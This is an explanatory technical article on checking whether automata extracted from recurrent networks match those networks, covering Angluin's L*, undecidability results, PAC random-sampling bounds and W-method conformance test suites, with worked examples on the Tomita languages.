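# Checking whether an automaton extracted from a neural network matches the network: random sampling, conformance tests and fidelity scores

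## Why agreement between a network and an automaton has to be tested

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol, it computes a new hidden state, a vector of perhaps fifty or several hundred numbers, from the previous hidden state and that symbol. A small classifier turns the last hidden state into an output, which in the simplest case is either accept or reject. Finite sequences over the network's alphabet are called words, and the words that such a network accepts make up its language.

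A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) also accepts or rejects words, but it has a finite number of states. It starts in a fixed state, follows exactly one transition for each symbol, and accepts the word if it ends in an accepting state. Because there are finitely many states, a program can search them to answer questions about all possible words, such as whether the automaton ever accepts one containing a forbidden pattern. No such program exists for networks in general, so since the 1990s researchers have extracted automata from trained networks and analysed those instead. What they prove about the automaton holds for the network only on words where the two agree.

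Consider a DFA with five states that recognises the language Tomita 3, which contains the words over 0 and 1 in which no odd-length run of 1s comes before an odd-length run of 0s. The DFA starts in state A, where there has been no odd run of 1s. From A, a 0 stays in A and a 1 leads to B, where the current run of 1s is odd. From B, a 1 leads back to A and a 0 leads to C, which rejects because an odd run of 1s now comes before a single 0. From C, a second 0 makes the run of 0s even and leads to D, which accepts. A 1 from C instead completes the odd run of 0s and leads to E, which rejects whatever follows. From D, a 0 leads back to C and a 1 stays in D, because further runs of 1s no longer matter. The automaton therefore accepts 100, rejects 10, and rejects 101 with all its continuations.

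### The L* loop

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, the algorithm on which much of the later work is based. L* learns an unknown DFA by sending two kinds of query to a "teacher". A membership query checks whether a given word is in the language. An equivalence query checks whether the current hypothesis, a complete automaton, is right about all words. If it is not, the teacher must return a counterexample, which is a word the hypothesis classifies wrongly.

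L* records the answers to membership queries in a table. Each row stands for a word that leads to some state, each column for a word appended as a test, and each entry shows whether the combined word is in the language. Words whose rows differ must lead to different states. Once every one-symbol extension of a row's word has the same entries as an existing row, L* builds a hypothesis automaton from the table and makes an equivalence query. A counterexample adds a new row and a new column, and L* repeats the process.

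On Tomita 3, the table begins with the empty word as its only row and column. The empty word, 0 and 1 all belong to the language, so the first hypothesis has a single state that accepts everything. The shortest counterexample, 10, adds the row 1 and the column 0. Filling the table then adds two more rows, and the second hypothesis has four states. Its only error is to treat 100 like 1, merging D with B, because the two words give the same results both alone and with a 0 appended. Of the 63 words of at most five symbols, the hypothesis misclassifies only 10010, which it accepts although the language excludes it. If the teacher returns this word, L* adds a fifth state and has the exact automaton. If the teacher misses it and accepts the hypothesis, L* stops with the wrong automaton.

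Learning takes a modest number of queries as long as the teacher is reliable. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of University of Oxford lecture notes, derives a limit of m equivalence queries when the smallest correct automaton has m states. With an alphabet of s symbols and counterexamples of at most n symbols, the table needs at most m²(1 + s) membership queries, and analysing the counterexamples takes about m log n more. Faster learners exist, but the most efficient ones all keep Angluin's arrangement with a teacher, according to the survey article *Model learning*, so they still need a good equivalence query.

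### What a network can and cannot answer

Running a trained network once on a word answers a membership query about that word, but this method can't answer an equivalence query because there are infinitely many words to check.

Two DFAs can be compared exactly even though there are infinitely many possible input strings. A program can step through both in parallel, and if they have m and n states, it visits at most m × n pairs of states. Marzouk (2020) notes in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines from Recurrent Neural Networks* that this comparison takes polynomial time. A network has no such list of states to step through. On a real computer it has finitely many hidden states, but a hidden state made of fifty 32-bit numbers has 2^1600 possible combinations, which is far too many to check.

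There may also be no DFA that matches the network. With idealised arithmetic, recurrent networks can recognise languages that no DFA can, the standard example being balanced parentheses. Among the strings of 1 to n + 1 opening parentheses, at least two must lead a DFA with n states to the same state. The DFA then treats those strings alike, although they need different numbers of closing parentheses. If a network had learned such a language, L* with a perfect teacher would never finish. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) saw some extractions grow past 30,000 states, so they set limits on time or size and kept the last hypothesis.

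### Undecidable and intractable cases

Weiss and colleagues called exact equivalence "likely to be intractable". Two years later, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that it is undecidable for one class of network. No algorithm can determine, for every network in this class and every weighted automaton, whether the two give all words the same weight. The networks are language models with one hidden layer, the ReLU activation function (which replaces negative numbers with zero) and rational numbers of unlimited precision. The weight a network gives a word is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the successive symbols and to the end of the word.

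The proof uses an automaton with one state and one symbol. At each step it continues or stops with probability ½, so a word of n symbols has weight 1/2^(n+1). Marzouk and de la Higuera then take any Turing machine with its input and construct a network that simulates the machine step by step as the network reads a word. One neuron stays at zero until the machine halts, then switches to one. While the neuron is at zero, the network also splits its probability evenly and matches the automaton exactly. After the switch, their weights differ. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent if and only if the machine never halts, which no general procedure can determine. The two may agree on every word of up to a billion symbols and differ on the word one symbol longer.

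No algorithm can compute a distance between such a network and an automaton either, since checking whether the distance is zero would decide equivalence. The network can be made to accept or reject words by setting a threshold c and accepting a word when its weight is at least c. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that no algorithm can decide whether such a network and a DFA accept any word in common. Their proof uses the DFA that accepts every word, so the question becomes whether the network accepts any word at all. This amounts to asking whether the network is equivalent to the one-state DFA that rejects every word.

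Limiting the length of the words helps only in principle. For words of at most m symbols the problem is EXP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve it. The proof relies on enormous values of m that take few digits to write down, but with ordinary alphabets, checking every word becomes impractical at much shorter lengths. An alphabet of two symbols gives about two million words up to length 20 and 2.5 × 10^30 up to length 100, while one of 28 symbols gives about 300 trillion words of exactly ten symbols.

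One positive result is that if the network's weights form a proper probability distribution over words, an algorithm can decide whether any word's weight differs between network and automaton by more than a given c. It enumerates words until the remaining ones have a total probability of at most c in each model, so none of them can differ by more than c. If the comparison is limited to words up to a given length, the question is NP-hard, and Marzouk and de la Higuera extend the hardness to LSTMs and GRUs, the two gated architectures common in practice, and to networks that store each number in two bits. But the network in that proof is trivial, with two hidden neurons and no memory. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which is probabilistic and encodes a logical formula in the many paths it follows for a single word. A DFA follows only one path per word, so the theorem leaves open how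 hard the comparison with a DFA would be.

*Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, by Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, describes equivalence as "undecidable in general". "In general" matters here because the undecidability theorems only rule out a method that works for every network in a class. A proof about one particular network is still possible, and for networks with finite precision the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

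### Refuting and confirming

The remaining option is testing. If the network and the hypothesis give different outputs on even one word, they don't match, and anyone can confirm this by running both on that word again. But no number of agreements proves a match, because infinitely many regular languages (languages that some DFA recognises) fit any finite set of membership answers, according to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw. For example, the four-state hypothesis for Tomita 3 is wrong even though it agrees with the correct automaton on every word of up to four symbols.

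Checks more refined than running a list of words can also miss disagreements between the automaton and the network. Weiss and colleagues look for counterexamples by comparing the proposed automaton with a simplified version of the network's hidden states. They guarantee that every counterexample they return is genuine, but not that an automaton they accept matches the network. An "equivalence query" on a network is always a search for counterexamples, and a "yes" means that the search found none.

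### The network and the language it was trained on

An extraction involves the language the network was meant to learn, the network itself, and the hypothesis, which is the automaton extracted from the network. Accuracy on a test set compares the network with the intended language, while an equivalence check compares the hypothesis with the network. These comparisons are easy to confuse, especially when the hypothesis recognizes exactly the intended language, as it did for Weiss and colleagues in 36 of 54 experiments on randomly generated regular languages. That result is encouraging, but if a network has picked up a flaw in training, an automaton for the intended language is the wrong model of it.

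Even networks with perfect scores can have such flaws. Weiss and colleagues trained a network on balanced parentheses to 100% accuracy on about 44,600 examples, but their extraction found an unbalanced word that the network accepts. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training words or 2,000 test words, but it accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. An automaton that rejected "25.net" would be right about email addresses but would not match the network, so a safety proof based on that automaton would not cover the network.

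### Two benchmarks

Most experiments in this field use networks trained on languages whose correct automaton is known, so that a researcher can tell a faulty extraction from a faulty network. The most common are seven languages over the symbols 0 and 1 from Tomita's 1982 paper *Dynamic Construction Of Finite Automata From Examples Using Hill-Climbing*. *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024) still uses them to compare L* with an older extraction method.

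| Tomita language | Words it contains | States of the smallest DFA | Accepted words of length 10 (of 1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s before an odd run of 0s | 5 | 274 |
| 4 | no 000 | 4 | 504 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and of 1s | 4 | 512 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 3 | 342 |
| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any block may be empty) | 5 | 176 |

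The automata are tiny, but the last column shows how much the languages differ as testing problems. Half of all words of length ten belong to Tomita 5. Tomita 1 and Tomita 2 each contain only one of the 1,024 words of that length, so a hypothesis that rejected all of them would look almost perfect in a random test.

The other benchmark, balanced parentheses, uses 28 symbols, made up of the two brackets and the letters a to z, which can appear anywhere. Because the language is not regular, a DFA can track nesting only to a limited depth. Weiss and colleagues used training words nested up to depth 11. They found that each hypothesis from L* typically handled nesting to some fixed depth and that each counterexample raised that depth by one. A check is therefore easy to grade on this benchmark by the nesting depth the hypothesis reaches before the check stops finding counterexamples.

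### Four ways to test

Researchers disagree about what should replace the equivalence query. Some draw random words and accept a hypothesis once it has matched the network on enough of them, with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bound on the remaining error. Angluin (1987), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, compared this criterion with equivalence queries. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, prefer conformance testing, which derives the test words from the hypothesis's states and transitions. Weiss and colleagues compare the network's hidden states with the hypothesis, and others with access to the internals try to prove that the network and automaton match. Others only measure fidelity, which is how often the automaton and network give the same output on a chosen set of inputs, as *Verification of Recurrent Neural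 Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) does for several Tomita languages.

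## The case for random sampling with a stated error bound

The simplest substitute for an equivalence query is a random test. The teacher draws words from a fixed probability distribution and accepts the hypothesis if it matches the network on all of them. Angluin suggested this in the paper that introduced L*, building on the PAC framework that Leslie Valiant had published in 1984. *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) used it to extract DFAs from neural networks, and *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks as a Method for Black Box* (Mayr, 2019) extended that work. The method is attractive because the teacher can calculate beforehand how many words to draw for a pass to support a stated error bound.

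### How many words to draw

Let q be the probability that the network and the hypothesis disagree on a word drawn from the sampling distribution. The value of q is unknown, but the teacher sets a tolerance ε, such as 1%, and the test should reject hypotheses with q above ε. Such a hypothesis agrees with the network on one random word with probability 1 − q, which is less than 1 − ε, and on all of m independent words with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this probability is below e^(−εm), so the chance that such a hypothesis passes shrinks exponentially as m grows.

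L* usually makes several equivalence queries, and each one is another chance for a bad hypothesis to slip through. The teacher therefore sets a limit δ on the total chance of accepting one and divides it among the queries. The first query gets δ/2, the second δ/4, and the i-th δ/2^i. These shares never add up to more than δ, however many queries L* makes, which matters because nobody knows the number in advance. The i-th test must then satisfy e^(−εm) ≤ δ/2^i. Taking logarithms and solving for m gives the sample size:

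m_i = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up.

For ε = δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is 4.605 and ln 2 is 0.693. At the first query, their sum is 5.298, and dividing it by ε gives 529.8, so the teacher draws 530 words. With ε = 0.001 and the same δ, the teacher draws 5,299 words at the first query.

| Tolerance ε | Failure probability δ | Words at the first query | Words at the fifth query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 74 | 130 |
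| 0.01 | 0.01 | 530 | 808 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 5,299 | 8,071 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 14,509 | 17,282 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 52,984 | 80,710 |

Reducing the error bound ε lengthens a test much more than reducing the failure probability by the same factor. At ε = 0.001, cutting the failure probability from one in a hundred to one in a million less than triples the length of the first test, whereas making ε ten times smaller makes the test ten times longer.

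Suppose a network has learned Tomita 3 exactly, and the teacher draws words uniformly from the 63 words of at most five symbols. The second hypothesis in the L* run described earlier has four states and is wrong only on 10010, so q is 1/63, or about 1.6%. With ε = δ = 0.01, the second query uses 600 words. The chance that none of them is 10010 is (62/63)^600, about 1 in 15,000, so L* almost certainly receives the counterexample and then finds the exact automaton.

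### What a pass means

The bound applies to the whole procedure. Before the teacher draws any words, the probability that learning will end with the teacher accepting a bad hypothesis, one whose q exceeds ε, is at most δ. This differs from the probability that a particular accepted hypothesis is bad, which also depends on how many bad hypotheses the learner tends to propose.

The calculation also requires a fresh sample at every equivalence query. L* builds each new hypothesis to fit the counterexamples it has already received, so agreement on those words is no evidence that the hypothesis matches the network elsewhere. q applies only to words from the chosen distribution, and the tolerated 1% could still include every word that matters for safety.

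Within those terms, the guarantee holds for every sampling distribution, provided the draws are independent. The formula contains ε, δ and the query's index, but not the number of neurons, the size of the alphabet or the number of states. The teacher needs only the network's outputs, so the test works equally well on a network available only as an online service. In *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021) stress that they need no knowledge of a network's structure, training process or training data, apart from the alphabet.

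The same approach can compare two networks without first extracting an automaton from either. Mayr and colleagues trained one network on Tomita 5 and a second on part of that language. Both passed a check that they accepted only words in Tomita 5, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.0001. The researchers then ran the learner on the set of words that the two networks classified differently. The resulting DFA led them to discover that the second network rejected the empty word.

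The bound also doesn't require the network to behave like a finite-state machine. Mayr and colleagues trained a network on balanced parentheses with one extra symbol, using 500,000 sequences of up to 20 symbols, and it made no errors on another 50,000. No DFA recognises this language, yet every extraction ended with a test that found no disagreements between the automaton and the network. At the strictest setting, with ε and δ both at 0.00005, the last test used about 295,000 words on average and the entire extraction took about 12 seconds. Either the network tracks nesting only to a limited depth, or the words on which it and the automaton disagree are too rare in the sampling distribution for a test of this size to find.

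### When learning does not stop

If the network's language is not regular, L* may never finish. In principle, this is less of a problem with random sampling than with a perfect teacher. For any sampling distribution and any ε > 0, there is a length beyond which all longer words have a total probability below ε. Only finitely many words are that length or shorter, and a DFA can store the network's classification of each one, so a DFA with error below ε always exists. If the teacher draws only words up to a fixed length, L* must also stop eventually, because it runs out of counterexamples.

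But the automaton may be very large. Memorising arbitrary answers to all words of up to 20 symbols over a two-symbol alphabet can take more than 100,000 states. Mayr warns that even loosening ε and δ does not guarantee that the algorithm will produce an automaton that passes, and this is certainly true once the automaton's size is limited.

Mayr and Yovine's solution was Bounded-L*, which limits the number of states and the length of membership queries. It works like L* with the random test until a hypothesis passes or reaches the state limit. At the limit, it returns the hypothesis even if it has failed the test. If filling the table would require a query longer than the limit, the algorithm stops and returns the last hypothesis it built.

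The algorithm checks the number of states against the limit only after building the automaton, so the result can slightly exceed it. With a limit of ten states, one of Mayr's experiments produced automata with 11 to 13 states.

These limits guarantee that learning ends, but it may still take too long. Mayr and colleagues could not extract a DFA in reasonable time from a network that classified DNA sequences. For another network, trained on the behaviour of a car's cruise control, all five runs at ε = 0.0001 exceeded a 200-second time limit.

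### A bound for an automaton that failed

An automaton returned at the limit has disagreed with the network on at least one word in its last test. The original guarantee no longer applies, but if the two disagreed on only a few of several hundred test words, q is unlikely to be large.

Mayr worked out what one such test implies, and Mayr and colleagues later proved a theorem for all possible outcomes of the algorithm. If a random word produces a disagreement with probability q, the probability of finding exactly k disagreements in a test of m words is C(m,k) q^k (1 − q)^(m−k), where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of m. Since q^k is at most 1, this probability is at most C(m,k) e^(−ε′(m−k)) if q is greater than some new tolerance ε′.

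The new tolerance has to be large enough to push this down to e^(−εm), which is the limit that the original test met. Solving for ε′ gives

ε′ = (εm + ln C(m,k)) / (m − k).

With no disagreements, C(m,0) is 1 and the formula gives ε. With 5 disagreements in 530 words and ε = 0.01, εm is 5.3. There are about 342 billion ways to choose 5 words out of 530, and the natural logarithm of that number is 26.56. Adding 5.3 and dividing by 525 gives 0.0607, so the bound rises from 1% to about 6.1%.

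The theorem uses the largest value of ε′ over all queries up to the limit. For five disagreements, that value is 6.1% and comes from the first query, which has the smallest sample. The bound is therefore 6.1% even at the fifth query, where the formula would give 4.6% for 808 words. Mayr's earlier formula for a single test, which does not divide δ among the queries, gives 5.9% for five disagreements in 530 words.

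Most of the increase comes from the method of proof. The network and automaton disagreed on only 0.94% of the sample, but the proof drops the factor q^k, so it does not account for how improbable five disagreements are when q is small. An exact binomial calculation with the same failure probability, δ/2 for the first query, gives an upper limit of about 2.6%. The theorem is correct, but the exact calculation is better for anyone who needs a tight figure.

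The theorem's bounds also get worse quickly as disagreements accumulate. In the cruise-control experiment, Mayr and colleagues got an average bound of 7.3% when they asked for ε = 0.01 and 22.7% when they asked for ε = 0.001. For a network trained on two kinds of brackets, the average bound rose from 0.56% at ε = 0.005 to 4.4% at ε = 0.0005 and 16.2% at ε = 0.00005. A smaller ε makes the test stricter, but a stricter test does not improve the result if the learner cannot reach a matching automaton within its limits.

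### Five networks

Mayr tried Bounded-L* on five LSTM networks with error rates from 0% to 43% on their own tasks. The automaton only has to match the network, including its errors.

| Language used for training | Network's error on that language | Limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The empty word and all words over a and b that end in a | none on the test sets | none reached | all 100 runs passed and gave the exact automaton |
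| An automaton from earlier research | 43% | 10 states | all 20 runs reached the limit, with 6 different automata |
| The same automaton, with new training data | 33% | queries of 12 symbols | all 20 runs reached the limit, with 11 different automata |
| The alternating bit protocol, a communication protocol | 25% | queries of 5 symbols | 2 different automata, one of which usually passed |
| Actions on a shopping website | 0.006% | 10 states, queries of 16 symbols | 6 different automata |

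In the last four experiments, ε and δ were both 0.05. Mayr also measured the disagreement between each automaton and its network on 20 random test sets, and the results were consistent with the calculated bounds. For the second network, the measured disagreement was below the original 5% tolerance, although every automaton had failed its test. For the third, it was above 5% for all eleven automata.

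The extracted automaton also varied from run to run in the experiments. The eleven automata extracted from the third network had between 4 and 27 states, because different random samples gave L* different counterexamples and so led to different hypotheses. Even when two automata pass the test, the guarantee limits only how much each disagrees with the network, so they can disagree with each other on up to 2ε of the words. Mayr calls this variability a key concern. On the shopping site, the network accepted a purchase from a cart that the customer had just emptied, while most of the extracted automata rejected it.

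### Allowing some disagreements

The second network in the table suggests that a test demanding perfect agreement often rejects good hypotheses. In a test of 530 words with ε = 0.01, a hypothesis with q = 0.5%, half the tolerance, passes only 7% of the time. Even at q = 0.1%, it fails about 40% of the time. When no small automaton matches the network exactly, the learner keeps adding states to handle rare counterexamples, even though its hypothesis may already have been good enough.

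The teacher could instead allow a few disagreements and draw more words to compensate. Mayr derived a sample size for this but decided against using it, because the test took a lot of computation, did not ensure that learning would stop, and gave the same guarantee as the test that allows no disagreements.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues use a simpler version in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (2025). Their networks read sequences of numbers, such as prices or sensor readings. A DFA is unsuitable because there are infinitely many possible symbols, so the team extracts deterministic register automata instead. These have finitely many states plus a few registers, each of which stores a number for comparison with later ones. For example, an automaton that recognises strictly increasing sequences needs one register to store the previous number.

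The teacher chooses a permitted share of disagreements a, a margin γ and a failure probability δ. It draws n sequences and rejects the automaton if there are more than an disagreements, where an is a times n. Suppose the true probability of disagreement, q, is greater than a + γ. The automaton can then pass only if the share of disagreements in the sample is more than γ below q. According to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, the chance of this is at most e^(−2nγ²). Setting that equal to δ gives

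n = ln(1/δ) / (2γ²), rounded up.

Hong and colleagues set a, γ and δ to 0.05. The formula then gives 600 sequences, and the automaton passes if it disagrees with the network on at most 30 of them. An automaton that passes agrees with the network on at least 90% of sequences from the distribution, with 95% confidence. The 90% comes from subtracting both the permitted share of disagreements (5%) and the margin (5%) from 100%.

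Tightening the margin requires many more sequences because the number needed grows as 1/γ². With γ and δ both at 0.01, the test needs 23,026 sequences. A single test that permits no disagreements needs only 461, one fiftieth as many, to rule out a q above 1% with the same failure probability. The longer test does, however, give a hypothesis with a few rare errors a good chance of passing.

Much of the tolerant test's extra length comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't take into account that disagreements are rare. With the sharper Chernoff bound, which does, permitting 1% disagreements and ruling out more than 2% with a 1% failure probability requires 1,477 sequences instead of 23,026, so a tolerant test can be far less than fifty times as long as a strict one.

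### Recurrent networks and transformers

Hong and colleagues applied their test to LSTMs and transformers trained on 19 tasks. Seven were versions of the Tomita languages with numbers as symbols, and eleven were trends such as a single peak or a series of ever higher peaks and troughs. The last was to recognise images of a handwritten 1, with each image given as a sequence of the average brightness of each row.

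Their learner makes random changes to an automaton and keeps mostly those that improve its score on a set of examples. It is not guaranteed to find a good automaton, and on their version of Tomita 5 it reached only 79% accuracy after more than 12 minutes. But the sampling bound holds for this method just as it does for L*, because it does not depend on how the learner produced its hypothesis.

The researchers also wanted to know whether small changes to a sequence would change the output. For each sampled sequence on which the network and automaton agreed, an exact algorithm searched for a nearby sequence to which the automaton gave a different output. If the network's output changed there too, the network was not robust at the sampled sequence, and the run ended. If the network's output stayed the same, the nearby sequence was a new disagreement and went back to the learner. An automaton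 passed only if it stayed within the 30 permitted disagreements and the search found no new ones nearby.

The 190 runs covered every combination of 19 tasks, two types of network and five ways of measuring distance between sequences. The automaton passed in 38 runs, 142 ended with an example of non-robust behaviour by the network, and ten were inconclusive. The fidelity guarantee therefore applies to 38 automata, all of which agreed with their networks on at least 95.2% of the sampled sequences. In a sample of 600, that means at most 29 disagreements, one below the limit.

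The 95% confidence applies to a single round of testing, but an extraction can go through several rounds before an automaton passes. Unlike the formula for L*, this one does not divide the failure probability δ among the rounds. Hong and colleagues point out that if there are at most B rounds, each should use δ/B. For ten rounds, this raises the sample per round from 600 to 1,060 sequences. With only 600 per round, the proof guarantees a total confidence of just 50%.

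## The case for test suites built from the automaton's structure

Unlike a PAC test, conformance testing uses the hypothesis to choose the test words. A hypothesis with five states over two symbols has ten transitions, so a tester can visit each one and check where it leads. Engineers developed this approach to check whether a circuit or program behaves like its design. In automata learning, the hypothesis takes the place of the design, and the network that of the circuit or program. Muškardin and colleagues combined automata learning with conformance testing on recurrent networks, treating each network as a black box.

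### The W-method

The classic way to build such a test suite is the W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii published in 1973 and Tsun Chow published independently in 1978. Every test word consists of an access word, a middle part and a suffix. The access word leads to a state of the hypothesis or across one of its transitions. The middle part is any word of up to k symbols, including the empty word. The suffix helps identify the state the network has reached.

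For the five-state automaton for Tomita 3, the empty word, 1, 10, 100 and 101 lead to the states A, B, C, D and E. Adding a 0 or a 1 to each of these words covers the ten transitions. Together with the empty word, this makes eleven access words. Three suffixes are enough to tell any two states apart:

| State | Empty suffix | Suffix 0 | Suffix 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | accept | accept | reject |
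| B | accept | reject | accept |
| C | reject | accept | reject |
| D | accept | reject | reject |
| E | reject | reject | reject |

No two rows are the same. Two suffixes could not achieve this, because two accept-or-reject outputs have only four combinations.

In the hypothesis, a 1 from D leads back to D. To check this transition, the tester runs the network on the access word 1001 and its extensions 10010 and 100110. If the network accepts 1001 and rejects the other two, its outputs match the row for D.

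The middle parts are meant to find network states that the hypothesis lacks. The four-state hypothesis from the L* run described earlier merges D with B and wrongly accepts 10010. The hypothesis has nine access words, and the empty suffix and the suffix 0 together distinguish its states. With k = 0, the suite contains 14 different words, and the hypothesis passes them all. With k = 1, it contains 29, including 10010, which consists of the access word 100, the middle part 1 and the suffix 0.

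### Why a complete suite exists

If two conditions hold, the W-method's test suite provably exposes any difference between the network and the hypothesis. The first is that the network accepts exactly the same words as some DFA with at most k more states than the hypothesis. The second is that no two states of the hypothesis are equivalent, which is always true of a hypothesis from L*. In the example above, the correct automaton has one more state than the hypothesis, so the suite with k = 1 is guaranteed to expose the error.

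*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) sets out the proof in two steps. Let the hypothesis have n states, and call the DFA that matches the network the true automaton. In the hypothesis, n of the access words lead to n different states, which the suffixes distinguish. The network gave the same outputs on these tests, so the n words must also lead to n different states of the true automaton, which has at most k other states.

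Every state of the true automaton can be reached by a route that never visits a state twice. After the route leaves the last of the n known states on it, it passes only through the remaining states, of which there are at most k, so at most k symbols remain. Each state can therefore be reached by one of the n access words followed by at most k symbols.

Each word in this collection leads to a pair of states, one in the hypothesis and one in the true automaton. The two states have the same output because the suite contains the word itself. If both machines then read another symbol, the true automaton moves to a state that some word v in the collection also reaches, so it gives the same outputs on the suffixes after the extended word as after v. The hypothesis agreed with the network on all of these tests, so its outputs after the two words are also the same. Since the suffixes distinguish all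 of the hypothesis's states, it must be in the same state after both words. The new pair is therefore the one that v reaches. However many symbols the machines read, they only visit pairs reached by words in the collection, and the outputs in every such pair agree.

### What the suite costs

Over two symbols there are 2^(k+1) − 1 middle parts of up to k symbols, so each increase of k by one roughly doubles the suite. For the five-state automaton, the numbers are:

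| k | Middle parts | Times 11 access words | Times 3 suffixes | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11 | 33 | 23 |
| 1 | 3 | 33 | 99 | 47 |
| 5 | 63 | 693 | 2,079 | 767 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 22,517 | 67,551 | 24,575 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 23,068,661 | 69,205,983 | 25,165,823 |

Many combinations produce the same word, and removing the duplicates cuts the larger suites by almost two thirds. A modern computer could still run a small network on 25 million short words, but k = 40 would require about 26 trillion. Larger alphabets make the suites much larger. With the 28 symbols of the balanced-parentheses benchmark, a five-state hypothesis has 141 access words and, at k = 5, 17.8 million middle parts. That gives 2.5 billion combinations before the tester adds any suffixes.

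No black-box method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case, because the extra states may form a combination lock that opens for only one exact sequence of symbols. Angluin proved a similar limit for learning. A learner that has membership queries and only an upper bound on the number of states may need exponentially many queries, as *CALF* (van Heerdt, Sammartino and Silva, 2017) recounts.

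### Smaller suites

The Wp and HSI methods use a smaller set of suffixes for each state instead of adding every suffix to every word. The Wp method keeps the full set for words that reach a state within the first k steps and uses the smaller sets after the final transition. The HSI method uses the smaller sets throughout, but the sets for any two states must share a suffix that distinguishes those states.

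In the Tomita 3 automaton, only states B and D need the suffix 10, which distinguishes them from each other. The other three states need only the empty suffix and 0. At k = 0, the HSI method therefore reduces the suite from 23 different words to 18. The middle parts stay the same, so the suite still grows exponentially with k.

Kruger and colleagues shrink the middle parts by limiting which inputs they can contain. In their coffee machine example, the inputs "tea" and "espresso" never change the state of the hypothesis. Leaving them out of the middle parts reduces the suite from 112 tests to 12. The shorter suite is still complete if the tested system meets an extra assumption about which inputs matter, but a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot confirm that assumption.

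Balanced parentheses would suit this method well, since 26 of the 28 symbols are letters that should not change the state. At k = 5, the W-method appends about 500 million words of up to six symbols to the access word of each state, before the suffixes are added. Kruger and colleagues keep the full alphabet for the last two of these symbols and restrict only those before them. If the restricted part contains only brackets, at most 25,203 combinations remain. However, the tests could then miss a network that miscounts brackets after a long run of letters.

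### Extra steps instead of extra states

The proof of completeness uses the number of extra states only once, to show that every state of the true automaton can be reached by an access word followed by at most k more symbols. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, assume this directly. A "fault domain" is the set of systems for which a test suite is guaranteed to find every error. Their fault domain contains every system whose states all lie within k steps of a state reached by an access word, however many states the system has.

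This domain is far larger than the traditional one. For a hypothesis with five states over two symbols and k = 10, the traditional theorem covers systems with up to 15 states, while the new domain includes some with as many as 6,143. For a model of the FreeBSD operating system's TCP server with 55 states and 13 inputs, k = 2 already allows up to 9,309 states. Vaandrager and Melse also include every system in which two of the access words lead to equivalent states, because the suite detects these too. This addition makes their guarantee cover everything the traditional theorem covers.

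They prove that the W, Wp and HSI methods are all complete for the larger domain without any extra tests. The newer H, SPY and SPYH methods, which produce shorter suites, are not complete for it. Their example for SPYH is a turnstile with two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, inserting a coin and pushing the bar. SPYH produces five tests that expose every faulty turnstile with up to three states. But a faulty turnstile with five states passes all five tests and goes wrong on coin, push, coin, push, even though each of its states is at most one step from a state that an access word reaches. Some tests that seem redundant in the older suites therefore help detect faulty machines with more states.

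A limit on the number of steps is easier to defend than a limit on the number of states, but it is still an assumption. Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often faulty systems fall within their domain for small k. The number of states can also be misleading, because a domain that includes some systems with 6,143 states excludes a 20-state system whose extra states form a chain of more than ten steps.

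*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the W-method to automata whose transitions do more than lead to a single next state. In a non-deterministic automaton, a symbol can lead from one state to several, and the automaton accepts a word if at least one path ends in an accepting state. In a weighted automaton, each transition carries a number, and the output for a word is also a number.

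The extension can make suites much smaller. For example, take the language of words over a and b whose (n + 1)th symbol from the end is a. A non-deterministic automaton needs n + 2 states to recognise it, but the smallest DFA needs 2^(n+1). The suite for the DFA grows exponentially with n, while the suite of Kocsis and colleagues grows only with n². However, the two suites are complete for different systems. For n = 2 and k = 0, the smaller suite contains 24 words, and the only DFAs it covers are those with at most four states.

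Kocsis and colleagues use whole numbers in their examples with weights. They expect probabilistic automata to need further analysis, because the suite requires exact output probabilities, which testers often have to estimate from samples. Their framework does not yet include the Wp and HSI methods.

### Randomised guided tests

Running a complete suite is often impractical, so many tools draw words from it at random. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) uses such a tester to learn models of 18 compiled programs. The tester picks an access word at random, adds a suffix from the set for the state the word should reach, and repeats until it finds a counterexample.

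The random-W method is similar but gives every state of the hypothesis the same number of tests. Each test starts with the access word for the state, continues with a random walk of fixed length and ends with a random suffix from the W-method's set. For the four-state hypothesis with walks of two symbols, a test has a 1 in 32 chance of being 10010, because the access word must be 10 (1 in 4), the walk 01 (1 in 4) and the suffix 0 (1 in 2).

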